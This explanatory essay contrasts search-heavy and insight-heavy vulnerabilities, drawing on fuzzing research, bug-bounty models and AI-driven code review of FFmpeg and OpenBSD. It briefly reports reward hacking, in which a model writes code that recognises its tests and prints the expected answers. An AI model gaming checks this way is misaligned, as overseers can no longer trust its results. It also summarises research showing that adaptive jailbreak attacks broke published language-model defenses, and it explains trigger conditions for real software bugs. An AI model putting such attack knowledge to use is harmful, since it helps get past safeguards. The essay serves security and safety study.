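# Search-Heavy and Insight-Heavy Vulnerabilities, and What Each Implies for Defense

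## What makes a vulnerability search-heavy or insight-heavy

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone get a result the system's designers meant to prevent. The term comes from computer security, where the flaw is usually a mistake in a program, but language models and the procedures that train them have vulnerabilities too. A machine can find some vulnerabilities by trying millions of inputs until one causes a crash. Others stay hidden, sometimes in work that many experts have read, until someone thinks of a new way to look. This difference matters for defense because limiting the number of attempts hinders an attacker who needs millions of them but does little to stop one who needs three.

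Software bugs are the oldest case. Suppose a picture viewer reads in a file's header that the image has 1,000 pixels, sets aside memory for 1,000, and then copies in everything that follows. If the file contains 5,000 pixels, the viewer writes the extra 4,000 over neighboring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra data carefully may be able to take over the program.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developers built it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse a request for help with making a poison, then answer the same request when it is reworded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the user in a jailbreak works against the intent of the model's designer.

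Reward hacking happens during a model's training. The developer sets a task, scores the result automatically, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. If the task is to write a program that passes ten tests, the model may produce one that recognizes those tests and prints the expected answers. This program gets a perfect score but is useless. It can arise without an attacker because training samples many behaviors and strengthens the ones that score well.

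A **search-heavy vulnerability** is one found mainly by making many attempts in a known space of possibilities. An **insight-heavy vulnerability** is one found mainly through a new idea about where or how to look, after which a few attempts are enough. These are working labels, not an established taxonomy, for a difference that several authors have described in their own terms. Nasr and colleagues come closest when they remark that human ingenuity produces most new attacks in computer security, except where an attacker can pose the task as a simple search. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction within software: automated tools depend on rules and checks that someone can write down, but some vulnerabilities are hard to capture that way, and guessing where they might lie has taken human expertise.

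Psychologists drew a similar distinction for puzzles much earlier. In *Insight Problem Solving*, Batchelder and Alexander (2012) contrast "move problems" with "insight problems". A move problem gives the solver a starting position, a goal and a list of permitted moves, and the solver looks for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. An insight problem can be represented in several ways. The one the solver is likely to try first cannot lead to a solution, but a better one leads there quickly. Batchelder and Alexander list eight typical features of insight problems rather than a strict definition, and any given puzzle has many of these features but perhaps not all. "Search-heavy" and "insight-heavy" also need loose definitions, since most real discoveries involve both search and insight.

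### Search space, success signal and discovery curve

The search space is the set of candidates a finder tries. The candidates are files for the picture viewer, prompts for a jailbreak, and sequences of actions for a model in training. These sets are far too large to exhaust. There are 256^100 different files of just 100 bytes, a number with 241 digits. Every finder therefore works in a small part of the space, and much depends on how they choose it. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, reflects this in his definition of a "problem space", which he takes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It consists of the solver's mental picture of the problem, the goal, and the actions the solver will consider. An action that never occurs to the solver is outside the space, however easy it would be to carry out.

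The success signal is whatever shows the finder that an attempt worked, such as a crash, a forbidden answer, or a high reward. Some signals are all or nothing, while others also show progress, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief needs at most 40 tries. Modern fuzzers (programs that test other programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs) use signals that show progress. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a cycle in which the fuzzer generates inputs, observes what the program does with them, and uses the observations to generate better ones.

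Without a success signal, a search can trigger a flaw and fail to detect it. For example, a program that shows one customer another customer's invoice does not crash, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes will miss the flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), an analysis of the economics of bug-finding, notes that automated tools lowered the cost of finding certain classes of defect, especially those where a crash or a counterexample supplied evidence that a machine could check. It adds that an attacker must still turn a crash into something useful and reliable. A tester and an attacker may therefore search the same space with different success signals, and the attacker's is usually harder to obtain.

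The discovery curve plots the number of vulnerabilities found, or the chance of having found one, against effort. In the simplest model of fuzzing, random changes to inputs find bugs at a constant rate r, so the curve is a straight line with slope r. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* takes this model as the baseline for three decades of research. Better feedback is meant to multiply the slope.

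For a single vulnerability the curve has a different shape, and a short formula gives it. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01 and N = 90, this comes to 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 is therefore more likely than not to succeed within 90 tries. The table gives the result for other values.

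| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A search-heavy vulnerability is in the middle rows. A defender who cuts an attacker from 90 attempts to 10 lowers the chance of a break from 60% to 10%, which is a worthwhile reduction. An insight-heavy vulnerability starts in the top row, where the finder is trying things that cannot work and a thousand more attempts would not help. Once the finder has the right idea, the vulnerability moves to the bottom row, where a cap of ten attempts gives almost no protection.

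The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, which is often false. Suppose a jailbreak method works 2% of the time on half of all forbidden requests and never on the rest. One attempt on a randomly chosen request succeeds 1% of the time, so the formula predicts that 90 attempts on each request would succeed on about 60% of them. The method would actually succeed on about 42%, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%. When a curve levels off like this, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the system is safe against what remains or has flaws outside the space being searched.

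### The checkerboard

A puzzle from the 1940s shows how an idea can change the search space. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a 64-square checkerboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover the remaining board exactly?

Most people start by placing dominoes, mentally or on paper. There are very many arrangements, and all of them fail. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon discussed the puzzle in their 1990 paper *In Search of Insight* and wrote a program that worked through it by trial and error. According to Batchelder and Alexander, the program needed 758,145 domino placements to exhaust the possibilities.

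The alternative is to look at the colors. Adjacent squares on a checkerboard differ in color, so every domino covers one black square and one white. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Since 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, counting the squares of each color once is enough to prove that the covering is impossible.

Both routes reach the same conclusion, but the second is shorter because the solver considers properties that every arrangement of dominoes must share instead of searching through the arrangements. When one standard method of automated proof starts from the obvious logical statement of the puzzle, the number of steps rises exponentially with the size of the board, while the color argument stays the same length. Paulson (1996) verified the result with a proof-checking program. The formal version was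 concise, and he called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

(The puzzle is an imperfect model of a vulnerability in one respect. There is no covering to find, so a person laying dominoes never gets a success signal, whereas a person hunting for a bug may get lucky. What carries over is the cost of working in the wrong space.)

Kaplan and Simon also varied how noticeable the decisive feature was. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports that a larger share of people solved the puzzle when its crucial features were more salient. A small nudge toward the right representation was enough to make the puzzle easier.

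### One flaw, several finders

It follows that "search-heavy" and "insight-heavy" describe how a particular finder got to a flaw, with the knowledge and tools that finder had. They are not fixed properties of the flaw, and the checkerboard again supplies evidence. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, a study in *Cognitive Science* (2019), compared chess players with other people on this puzzle. The chess players, who think about the color of squares all the time, solved it more often and reported a weaker "Aha!" experience. On a second insight puzzle, with eight coins and no use for chess knowledge, they struggled about as much as everyone else. What took a leap for one group was close to routine for the other. (The feeling itself is a poor test in any case: *Real World Problem-Solving*, a review, reports that an "Aha!" moment is neither necessary nor sufficient for insight.)

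Whether a vulnerability is search-heavy can depend on how the finder looks for it. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that looks for bugs, and reports cases where an input triggers the flaw only if several of its fields are right at once. One case involved a key written into the source code and an exact trigger string. If such a string had eight lowercase letters, a fuzzer guessing at random would face about 209 billion candidates for that field alone and would be very unlikely to find the flaw. Someone who reads the source code can copy the string and send it once, which takes almost no searching and little insight.

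It is also risky to infer that brute force can't find a flaw because experts found it by reasoning. Quantum key distribution shares secret keys by sending light in quantum states, and physicists who know the equipment well have found ways to attack it, including the Bright Illumination attack. *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (2025) argues that fuzzing could have exposed the underlying vulnerability, even if the tester knew only which inputs the device should accept. That judgment deserves some discount because it was made in hindsight, by people who already knew what they hoped to see. The paper also acknowledges that fuzzing might show that something is wrong without revealing which component is at fault.

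Whether a vulnerability is search-heavy or insight-heavy can also change over time. Batchelder and Alexander's marks of an insight problem include that a good representation leads quickly to the solution, and that people who failed to solve the problem grasp the answer quickly when they see it. Over more than 25 years, Batchelder gave more than two thousand students in a university course on problem solving a puzzle about a worm that eats its way through a shelf of encyclopedias. Only one student solved it in the ten minutes or so allowed, but almost all of them understood the answer once they heard it.

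Similarly, the first person to find an attack that rests on an idea may spend years on it, but everyone who reads the publication starts with the idea. Carrying out the attack may still take skill and equipment, and publication lets the system's owner repair it. But once the idea is public, a defender can no longer argue that the attack is unlikely because few people could have thought of it.

### Computer security and image classifiers

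Nasr and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use a short history of two fields to describe whether people have mostly found vulnerabilities through search or insight. The history is background to their experiments, in which they fully or substantially broke all twelve of the published language model defenses they tested.

They write that purely algorithmic methods rarely produce the best attacks in computer security and cryptography. Attackers use software tools but rely mostly on their own ingenuity. The exceptions they give are tasks that reduce to a simple search, such as fuzzing and password cracking.

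Research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture, went differently. The attacker wants to alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A simple algorithm calculates which direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, shifts all the pixels a little that way, and repeats, keeping the total change small. Procedures like this, which need little computation, broke defenses far more effectively than any person could. This is largely because of the success signal, which shows the attacker after every step whether the picture is getting closer to being mislabeled and which direction to go next.

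Researchers then applied the same approach to language models, with much less success. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, and a small change in wording can have a large effect on a model's behavior that is hard to predict. One well-known attack of this type takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues observe that expert humans routinely outperformed the algorithms through "creative trial-and-error". This method doesn't fit neatly under either label, because a person who tries forty wordings and learns from each refusal is both searching and revising their idea of what to search for.

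Their contrast between people and algorithms is different from the contrast between ideas and attempts. Even for image classifiers, they report that the best way to attack a new defense was usually for a human to write code tailored to it and then run that code, so a person supplied the idea and a machine did the searching. Machines have since begun to supply ideas as well. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, published a year later, lists forming hypotheses about where a codebase might be vulnerable among the jobs for which AI agents have proved effective. An insight-heavy vulnerability is therefore one that took an idea to find, whether the idea came from a person or a machine.

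### Is all discovery search?

One could object that the distinction is an illusion because insight is only search that nobody recorded. The person who thought of coloring the board, for example, may have tried symmetry, area and a few other ideas first.

Earlier research on problem solving supports this view. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* uses the phrase "nothing special" for Kaplan and Simon's position that insight problems are hard because the search space is huge or poorly defined, and solvers need good rules of thumb to get through it. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon called the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems vague and fluid, and saw no reason to think that artificial intelligence would need new, unknown techniques to deal with ill-structured ones. Attack research also lends some support. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods,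 reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system to improve it) as versions of the same four-step loop.

Ohlsson accepts much of this. He thinks search is a necessary part of solving any unfamiliar problem, because the solver has to try something, judge the outcome and try something else if it went badly. But he argues that the theory is incomplete because it does not explain where the space being searched comes from. Simon and Newell themselves wrote in 1971 that their answer raised the question of how people generate a problem space when they meet a new task. Ohlsson builds on the theory of search by proposing that the solver gets past an impasse by perceiving the problem afresh. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* also treats his account as an extension of that theory, not a rival to it.

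Solvers may also search through possible problem spaces, but that search lacks most of what makes searching within a single space tractable. Nobody has a list of the candidate spaces, and there is seldom a signal that a half-formed idea is getting closer to the right one. Batchelder and Alexander relate that in the late 1960s someone challenged the developers of the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's program, with the checkerboard problem, asking whether the program could learn to restructure a problem as well as search it. As of 2012, Batchelder and Alexander knew of no extension that did this across a variety of insight problems.

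So the useful question about any discovery is whether the finder already had the space that contained the flaw. If so, effort buys progress at a rate one can estimate, and a defender can try to slow it. If not, the estimate is worthless until the idea comes. There is also a practical difference in where the work takes place. Someone probing a language model that runs on a company's servers leaves a record of every attempt, which the company can count and limit. Running through ideas in one's head, or on one's own computer, leaves no record with the company at all. (The same goes for fuzzing a program that anyone can download, which is one reason limits on attempts do little for ordinary software.)

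The critic's position becomes stronger as AI agents improve. When an agent proposes one hypothesis after another about a body of code and tests each by trying to trigger the bug, it turns ideas into search candidates, each with a success signal and a price. *FuzzingBrain V2* reports that its system reproduced one memory bug after 31 minutes and about $28, but spent $135 on another without reproducing it before time ran out. Finding a flaw that once required a person with the right idea may then require only paying for enough hypotheses, provided the agent can form the right one.

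## Fuzzing: finding software bugs with random inputs

Programmers have used random inputs to find bugs for more than three decades. Each input costs almost nothing, while an AI agent may spend dollars on each hypothesis it tests about a program. In the early 1990s, Barton Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings of characters, and more than 24% of the programs crashed (Kato, Shirai et al., *Raise or Check?*, 2026). That work gave fuzzing its name.

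Miller's strings were blind guesses, but most fuzzers today are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program's code run on each input and use that record to choose what to try next.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure as a short loop. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, such as small image files for a picture viewer, and the fuzzer puts them in a pool. It then repeats these steps until the time runs out:

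1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or increasing a number.
3. Run the program on the changed input, recording which code runs and whether an error occurs.
4. If an error occurs, report it and save the input that caused it.
5. If no error occurs but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool.

The last step saves most of the work. Suppose the viewer rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte signature. A random guess at all four bytes has about one chance in 4.3 billion. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets slightly further into the code, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. Trying every value of each byte in turn would then take at most 1,024 runs, for the same reason that a combination lock with clicking wheels is easy to open.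 (A program that compares all four bytes in one operation gives no such help, which is one reason testers start from valid files.)

New coverage shows that a fuzzer is making progress, while an error shows that it has found a bug. Crashes alone are an unreliable sign of errors. When an oversized image makes the viewer write 4,000 extra pixels over neighboring memory, the viewer may keep running normally if that memory held nothing important. Reading past the end of a buffer is even less likely to cause a visible failure. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unfixed for two years, let outsiders read private keys and other data from beyond the end of a buffer in a server's memory while the server kept working.

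A memory-error detector makes such mistakes visible. The best known, AddressSanitizer, adds checks to the program's reads and writes of memory and surrounds each block of memory with forbidden strips. If the program touches a forbidden strip, it stops with an error report, so the fuzzer can detect an over-read that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Other detectors catch the use of memory that the program never filled in, arithmetic with undefined results, and conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time. Of the 23,907 bugs that Ding and Le Goues studied, 14% were chiefly dangerous reads of memory, the group that includes Heartbleed, which is now a standard demonstration for fuzzers.

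The signals also affect how quickly a fuzzer finds bugs. Ding and Le Goues found that the median time from a bug's introduction to its detection was 4.8 days, excluding bugs that were hard to reproduce or came up constantly. For timeouts, where an input makes the program run far too long, the median was 32 days. They suggest this is because coverage measures often don't count how many times a loop repeats, so nothing steers the fuzzer toward inputs that keep a loop going.

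A fuzzer also needs a harness, which *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes as a small piece of code that takes the fuzzer's raw bytes, turns them into the data the program expects, and calls the program's functions. People still write most harnesses by hand, so even this mechanical search usually starts with a person's judgment about where to look. The fuzzer can't find a bug in code that the harness never reaches.

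### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what a tester gains from more computing power. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group was 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, with four six-hour runs per program. Another 25 programs each had at least one known vulnerability, and LibFuzzer ran on each of them 20 times, for six hours each time. AFL ran on six more programs, mostly for four days at a time.

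Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines they wanted to represent. A bug that one machine found after 512 minutes counts as a one-minute find for 512 machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead.

On that assumption, 512 machines cut the time needed for 166 fuzzing runs to end in a crash from 5 hours 55 minutes to under a minute. This follows directly from dividing the time by the number of machines. In practice, known bugs are easy to find again, and doubling the machines halves the time it takes.

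In a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line fitted against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. If each doubling adds one new bug, finding ten more takes 1,024 (2^10) times as many machines. Extra machines helped even less on some programs. On Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

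The formula for the chance of at least one success in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, helps explain this. Imagine a program with one bug that appears on one input in 1,000, another on one in 2,000, another on one in 4,000, and so on. The most common bug has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 inputs. The next needs 2,000 inputs for the same chance, and the eleventh needs about a million. Each doubling of the number of inputs therefore finds about one more bug.

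This explanation works only if the bugs differ greatly in rarity. Böhme and Falk simulated a program with a thousand bugs whose rarities were spread over 32 doublings, and got the same straight line. With a single bug, the chance of finding it rose in proportion to the number of machines until discovery was almost certain. Because the simulated curves resemble the measured ones, they infer that real bugs are spread out in this way. The resemblance makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it independently.

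They illustrate the consequence with an imagined race. Google has stopped finding bugs in its software with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month would need about 250 million machines to find another five. (Böhme and Falk also say that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one. That looks too low by their own law, since five bugs for a hundredfold increase works out at about 0.75 per doubling.)

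Fuzzing would take more resources in practice, because machines have to share their pools of inputs. In a preliminary experiment, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their pools scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

### A fuzzer against a crowd

People slow down too, but not in the same way. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compare fuzzers with the crowd in a bug-bounty program, where a software owner pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. In their model the rate of discovery at time t is

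C t^(−a).

*C* is the initial rate, and *a* describes how quickly the rate of discovery falls. In the experiments Lohn and Jackson draw on, fuzzers had an *a* between 2 and 4, depending on the software. The crowd as a whole had an *a* of about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson interpret a small *a* as a sign of creativity, meaning the finder can still discover new vulnerabilities after the easier ones are gone.

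Adding up the rate from week 1 to week T gives the total number of finds:

C (T^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a).

This total approaches a ceiling of C / (a − 1) when a is greater than 1 and grows without limit when a is less than 1. At a = 1, the formula becomes C ln T, which grows by the same amount each time T doubles. This is the exponential increase in search effort that Böhme and Falk describe, so their result falls on the boundary between the two cases.

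Lohn and Jackson estimated C for the fuzzer from an earlier experiment on FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. In 18 days it produced 400 distinct crashes. Many crashes can come from one bug, and across all the software in that experiment 4,000 crashes came down to 363 bugs, so 400 crashes suggest about 36. With a = 3, the middle of the range, C works out at 85.5. Eighteen days is 2.57 weeks, and

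(85.5 / 2) × (1 − 1/2.57²) ≈ 36.

The ceiling is 85.5 / 2, or just under 43. Lohn and Jackson assumed that the crowd typically finds ten vulnerabilities in the first week, which gives C = 6 and a total of 10 × (T^0.6 − 1).

| Week | Fuzzer's total | Crowd's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 13 |
| 8 | 42 | 25 |
| 16 | 43 | 43 |
| 52 | 43 | 97 |
| 520 | 43 | 416 |

The fuzzer is far ahead for the first two months, but by then it has found almost all the bugs it can. The crowd overtakes it around week 16. More machines would help the fuzzer reach its limit of 43 bugs sooner but would not raise that limit.

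The exact week is not very meaningful. The crowd's total leaves out the ten vulnerabilities from its first week, and adding them back moves the crossing to about week 11. The ceiling also changes with a, since the same 36 bugs imply a ceiling of 59 if a is 2 and 39 if a is 4. The two columns also cover different software, and the fuzzer's column counts bugs of any kind while the crowd's counts only vulnerabilities.

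The model also ignores the fact that a program has finitely many vulnerabilities, so the crowd's curve must flatten eventually, though Lohn and Jackson saw no sign of this yet. Bounty programs often start with a burst of reports, and the crowd's curve fits only from the second week on. The fuzzers behind the estimate changed inputs without using coverage, so a modern fuzzer's rate of discovery might fall more slowly. Because a crowd is many people with different habits and tools, its low *a* may reflect a steady supply of new search spaces more than any one person's persistence.

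The largest omission is that the model's program never changes.

### When bugs appear in OSS-Fuzz

Since 2016, OSS-Fuzz has tested programs as their code changes. Volunteers or maintainers write a harness for a project, and the service rebuilds and fuzzes the project, usually every day. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects, according to Görz and colleagues.

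*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second found one in 20%. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5%, and it then stayed near 2.2% for thousands of sessions.

The steep start is to be expected when a fuzzer is first run on code with a backlog of old bugs. The long tail is harder to explain, because Lohn and Jackson's fuzzer should find practically nothing after a few months. The tail most likely persists because programmers keep adding bugs. Kato and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs.

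Coverage data point the same way. When a session found a bug, the share of code that the fuzzer reached had gone up or down about 80% of the time, compared with 39% of the time when it found nothing. An increase may mean that the fuzzer broke into an unexplored part of the program. Shirai and colleagues attribute the decreases mostly to large changes in the code, and they recommend extra fuzzing after such changes. (They could match only 5,465 bug reports to the right coverage records, a small part of the total.)

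Running a fuzzer on a new version of a program does not guarantee that it tests the new code. In the encryption library mbedtls, the codebase grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzer reached stayed almost constant. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more widely, using data on 61,444 bugs in 559 projects. In C, C++, Java and Rust projects, the fuzzers typically ran less than 10% of newly changed lines. The figure for Python projects was higher, at about 23%, but their bugs took longest to find, with a median of 26.8 days, compared with 7.0 for C and 9.5 for C++. To find a bug in a new line, a fuzzer needs an input that both runs the line and triggers the bug.

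Estimates of how long bugs survive vary widely. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days from introduction to detection. Keller and colleagues found a median of 324 days from introduction to repair, even though developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection. One probable reason for the gap is that Ding and Le Goues relied on OSS-Fuzz's own record of when each bug first appeared, which may miss time before fuzzing began. Kato and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz caught only 16.1% of 968 vulnerabilities in 15 projects on the day they entered the code. None of these figures include bugs that fuzzing never found.

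Harnesses mostly remain effective as they age. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects and found that average coverage fell only slightly over several years, and that old harnesses kept finding bugs. But about 5% of the entry points through which fuzzers reach a program lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The usual causes were new features, new checks on inputs, and changes in how the project was built. A 2024 security review of curl, a program for transferring data, found that curl's developers had "accidentally drastically shrunk the fuzzing coverage." They didn't notice because the fuzzer was still running every day.

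### Searching before the attacker does

Limiting attempts does little to protect software that anyone can download, but the software's owner can fuzz it first and fix the bugs found. An attacker who later uses the same fuzzer starts at the point where each new bug takes about twice as much effort to find as the last.

Fuzzers eventually stop finding new bugs, which helps defenders who want to clear out vulnerabilities before release. Lohn and Jackson argue that a fast search suits these defenders because it leaves few vulnerabilities for attackers. A more creative search that never runs out of vulnerabilities could keep finding them faster than software owners can deal with them.

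The early part of the search takes very little computing. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) fuzzed about 5,000 Ubuntu programs on one 30-core machine, for three days with each of two fuzzers. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, more than one per core-hour. An attacker can do the same to any program whose owner hasn't. Nikolić and Jain conclude that fuzzing many programs briefly takes much less computing per bug than fuzzing a few deeply, although it misses deeper bugs.

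Finding a bug first doesn't help defenders unless someone fixes it, because an attacker's fuzzer can easily find it again. Of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues' data, 22% were still unfixed when they collected it, and the median unfixed bug had been open for 437 days. OSS-Fuzz normally publishes its reports after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, so attackers can then learn about an unfixed bug without having to find it themselves. Developers usually act before then. Of the bugs they fixed, 90% were fixed within the 90 days.

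The search also has to start again whenever the code changes. Kato and colleagues simulated a system that predicted on which days a project had probably gained a vulnerability and ordered extra fuzzing for those days. They counted one day's normal fuzzing as one session. The strategy with the fewest extra sessions caught 121 of the 968 vulnerabilities in 11,084 sessions, or about 92 sessions each. Another caught 209 in 35,925, and the one with the most caught 278 in 188,985. Going from 209 to 278 took over 2,200 more sessions for each additional vulnerability. The strategies may not have caught the same vulnerabilities, so this is only a rough measure of how discovery slows as fuzzing increases, but the slowdown is what Böhme and Falk's results would lead one to expect.

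An owner's advantage lasts only as long as the attacker uses a similar search. A harness that reaches a neglected function, a detector for a different kind of error, or a fuzzer that understands the file format lets an attacker search where the owner may never have looked. One researcher who commented on Böhme and Falk's results observed that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can cut the computation needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Statistical methods can estimate how much more the current fuzzer would find with more time, but not how many bugs it cannot reach or recognize, and some of those have survived years of daily fuzzing.

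## AI code review: the FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs

FFmpeg, the video program behind Lohn and Jackson's estimate, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a bug in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains this bug and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Its authors work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its models look capable, but both programs are open source, so outsiders can check the explanations.

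### A marker that was also a slice number

The FFmpeg bug is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. When the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for every block position.

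Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mark positions that don't yet belong to a slice. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, counting from zero, the last slice is number 65,535. That number matches the marker at an empty position, so the decoder treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbor, writes outside its memory and crashes.

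The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the vulnerability critical, because it would let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, which they think would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Why random inputs get no partial credit

According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when the slice number is 65,535, and nothing steers a fuzzer toward that number. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input that reaches new code, but a file with 40,000 slices per frame can run the same lines as a file with four. Some fuzzers also roughly count repetitions, but AFL puts every count of 128 or more in one category, so it does not distinguish 128 slices from 65,536. The file must also be large, over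 300 kilobytes even at five bytes per slice, and fuzzers favor small files because those run faster.

A simple model shows how hopeless blind luck is here. Suppose that in a randomly generated frame, each slice has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another. The chance of getting at least 65,536 slices is then

0.999^65,535 ≈ 1 in 3 × 10^28.

Neither five million attempts nor five trillion would make a practical difference. This is not an estimate for FFmpeg, because real fuzzers also copy and repeat chunks of files. If the fuzzer could instead keep a file each time the number of slices doubled, it would need only 16 doublings, because 2^16 is 65,536.

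Someone reading the code can see the problem without building the file, because the 16-bit table, the marker and the unlimited counter are all in the source. Once the reader notices that 65,535 has two meanings, a single test file is enough to check whether the counter can get that high.

A fuzzer can also benefit from what a code reviewer notices. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on Imperial College London's website, describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore. A language model reviews the code and adds checks to the program for conditions that should always hold. A fuzzer then tries to break those conditions and gets credit for coming closer, partly on a logarithmic scale. In FFmpeg, a suitable condition would be that the slice number stays below 65,535, and each doubling of the number could count as progress.

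The essay's example is a bug in Little CMS, a color-management library. The library accepts two channel counts that disagree, 13 and 1, and stores them without an error. The crash comes later, in a different function, so the fuzzer gets no signal when the mismatched counts are stored. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than competing AI systems. The essay acknowledges an obvious weakness in CODE-AUGUR, which is that a model that misunderstands the code will write the same mistake into its checks.

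### The OpenBSD bug

The OpenBSD bug is in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data in order. When packets go missing, the receiver can tell the sender which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Mythos Preview found two mistakes in the code that updates this list. The code checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it began. And if one range both closed the only gap and opened a new one, the kernel (the core of the operating system) would write to an invalid address and crash.

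The crash required the start of the range to be below one number and above another that was at least as large. This would be impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but TCP's sequence numbers wrap around after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD's comparison works only for numbers less than half a turn apart. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could place it about half a turn from both numbers, where both comparisons came out true. The attacker could then crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

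Niels Provos, who added this code to OpenBSD in 1998, later reproduced the bug with AI models. Provos (2026) reports on APNIC's blog that only two of 4.3 billion possible values trigger it. A fuzzer that ran the function by itself went through the possibilities in seconds. Someone guessing over a network at 1,000 tries per second would need about 25 days on average, even if every other condition were met. Brute force could have found this bug long ago if anyone had thought to isolate that function and vary that value.

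### A thousand runs for one bug

Mythos Preview found both bugs by reading code, but Anthropic's method also involved a lot of search. In each run, Anthropic put an AI agent in an isolated environment with the program and its source code, and gave it a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed a suspicion, ran the program to test it, and repeated these steps until it either demonstrated a bug or had nothing to report.

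Anthropic assigned each agent a different file so that hundreds of agents wouldn't all find the same bug. It first had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that handled raw data from the internet or checked users' identities might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down.

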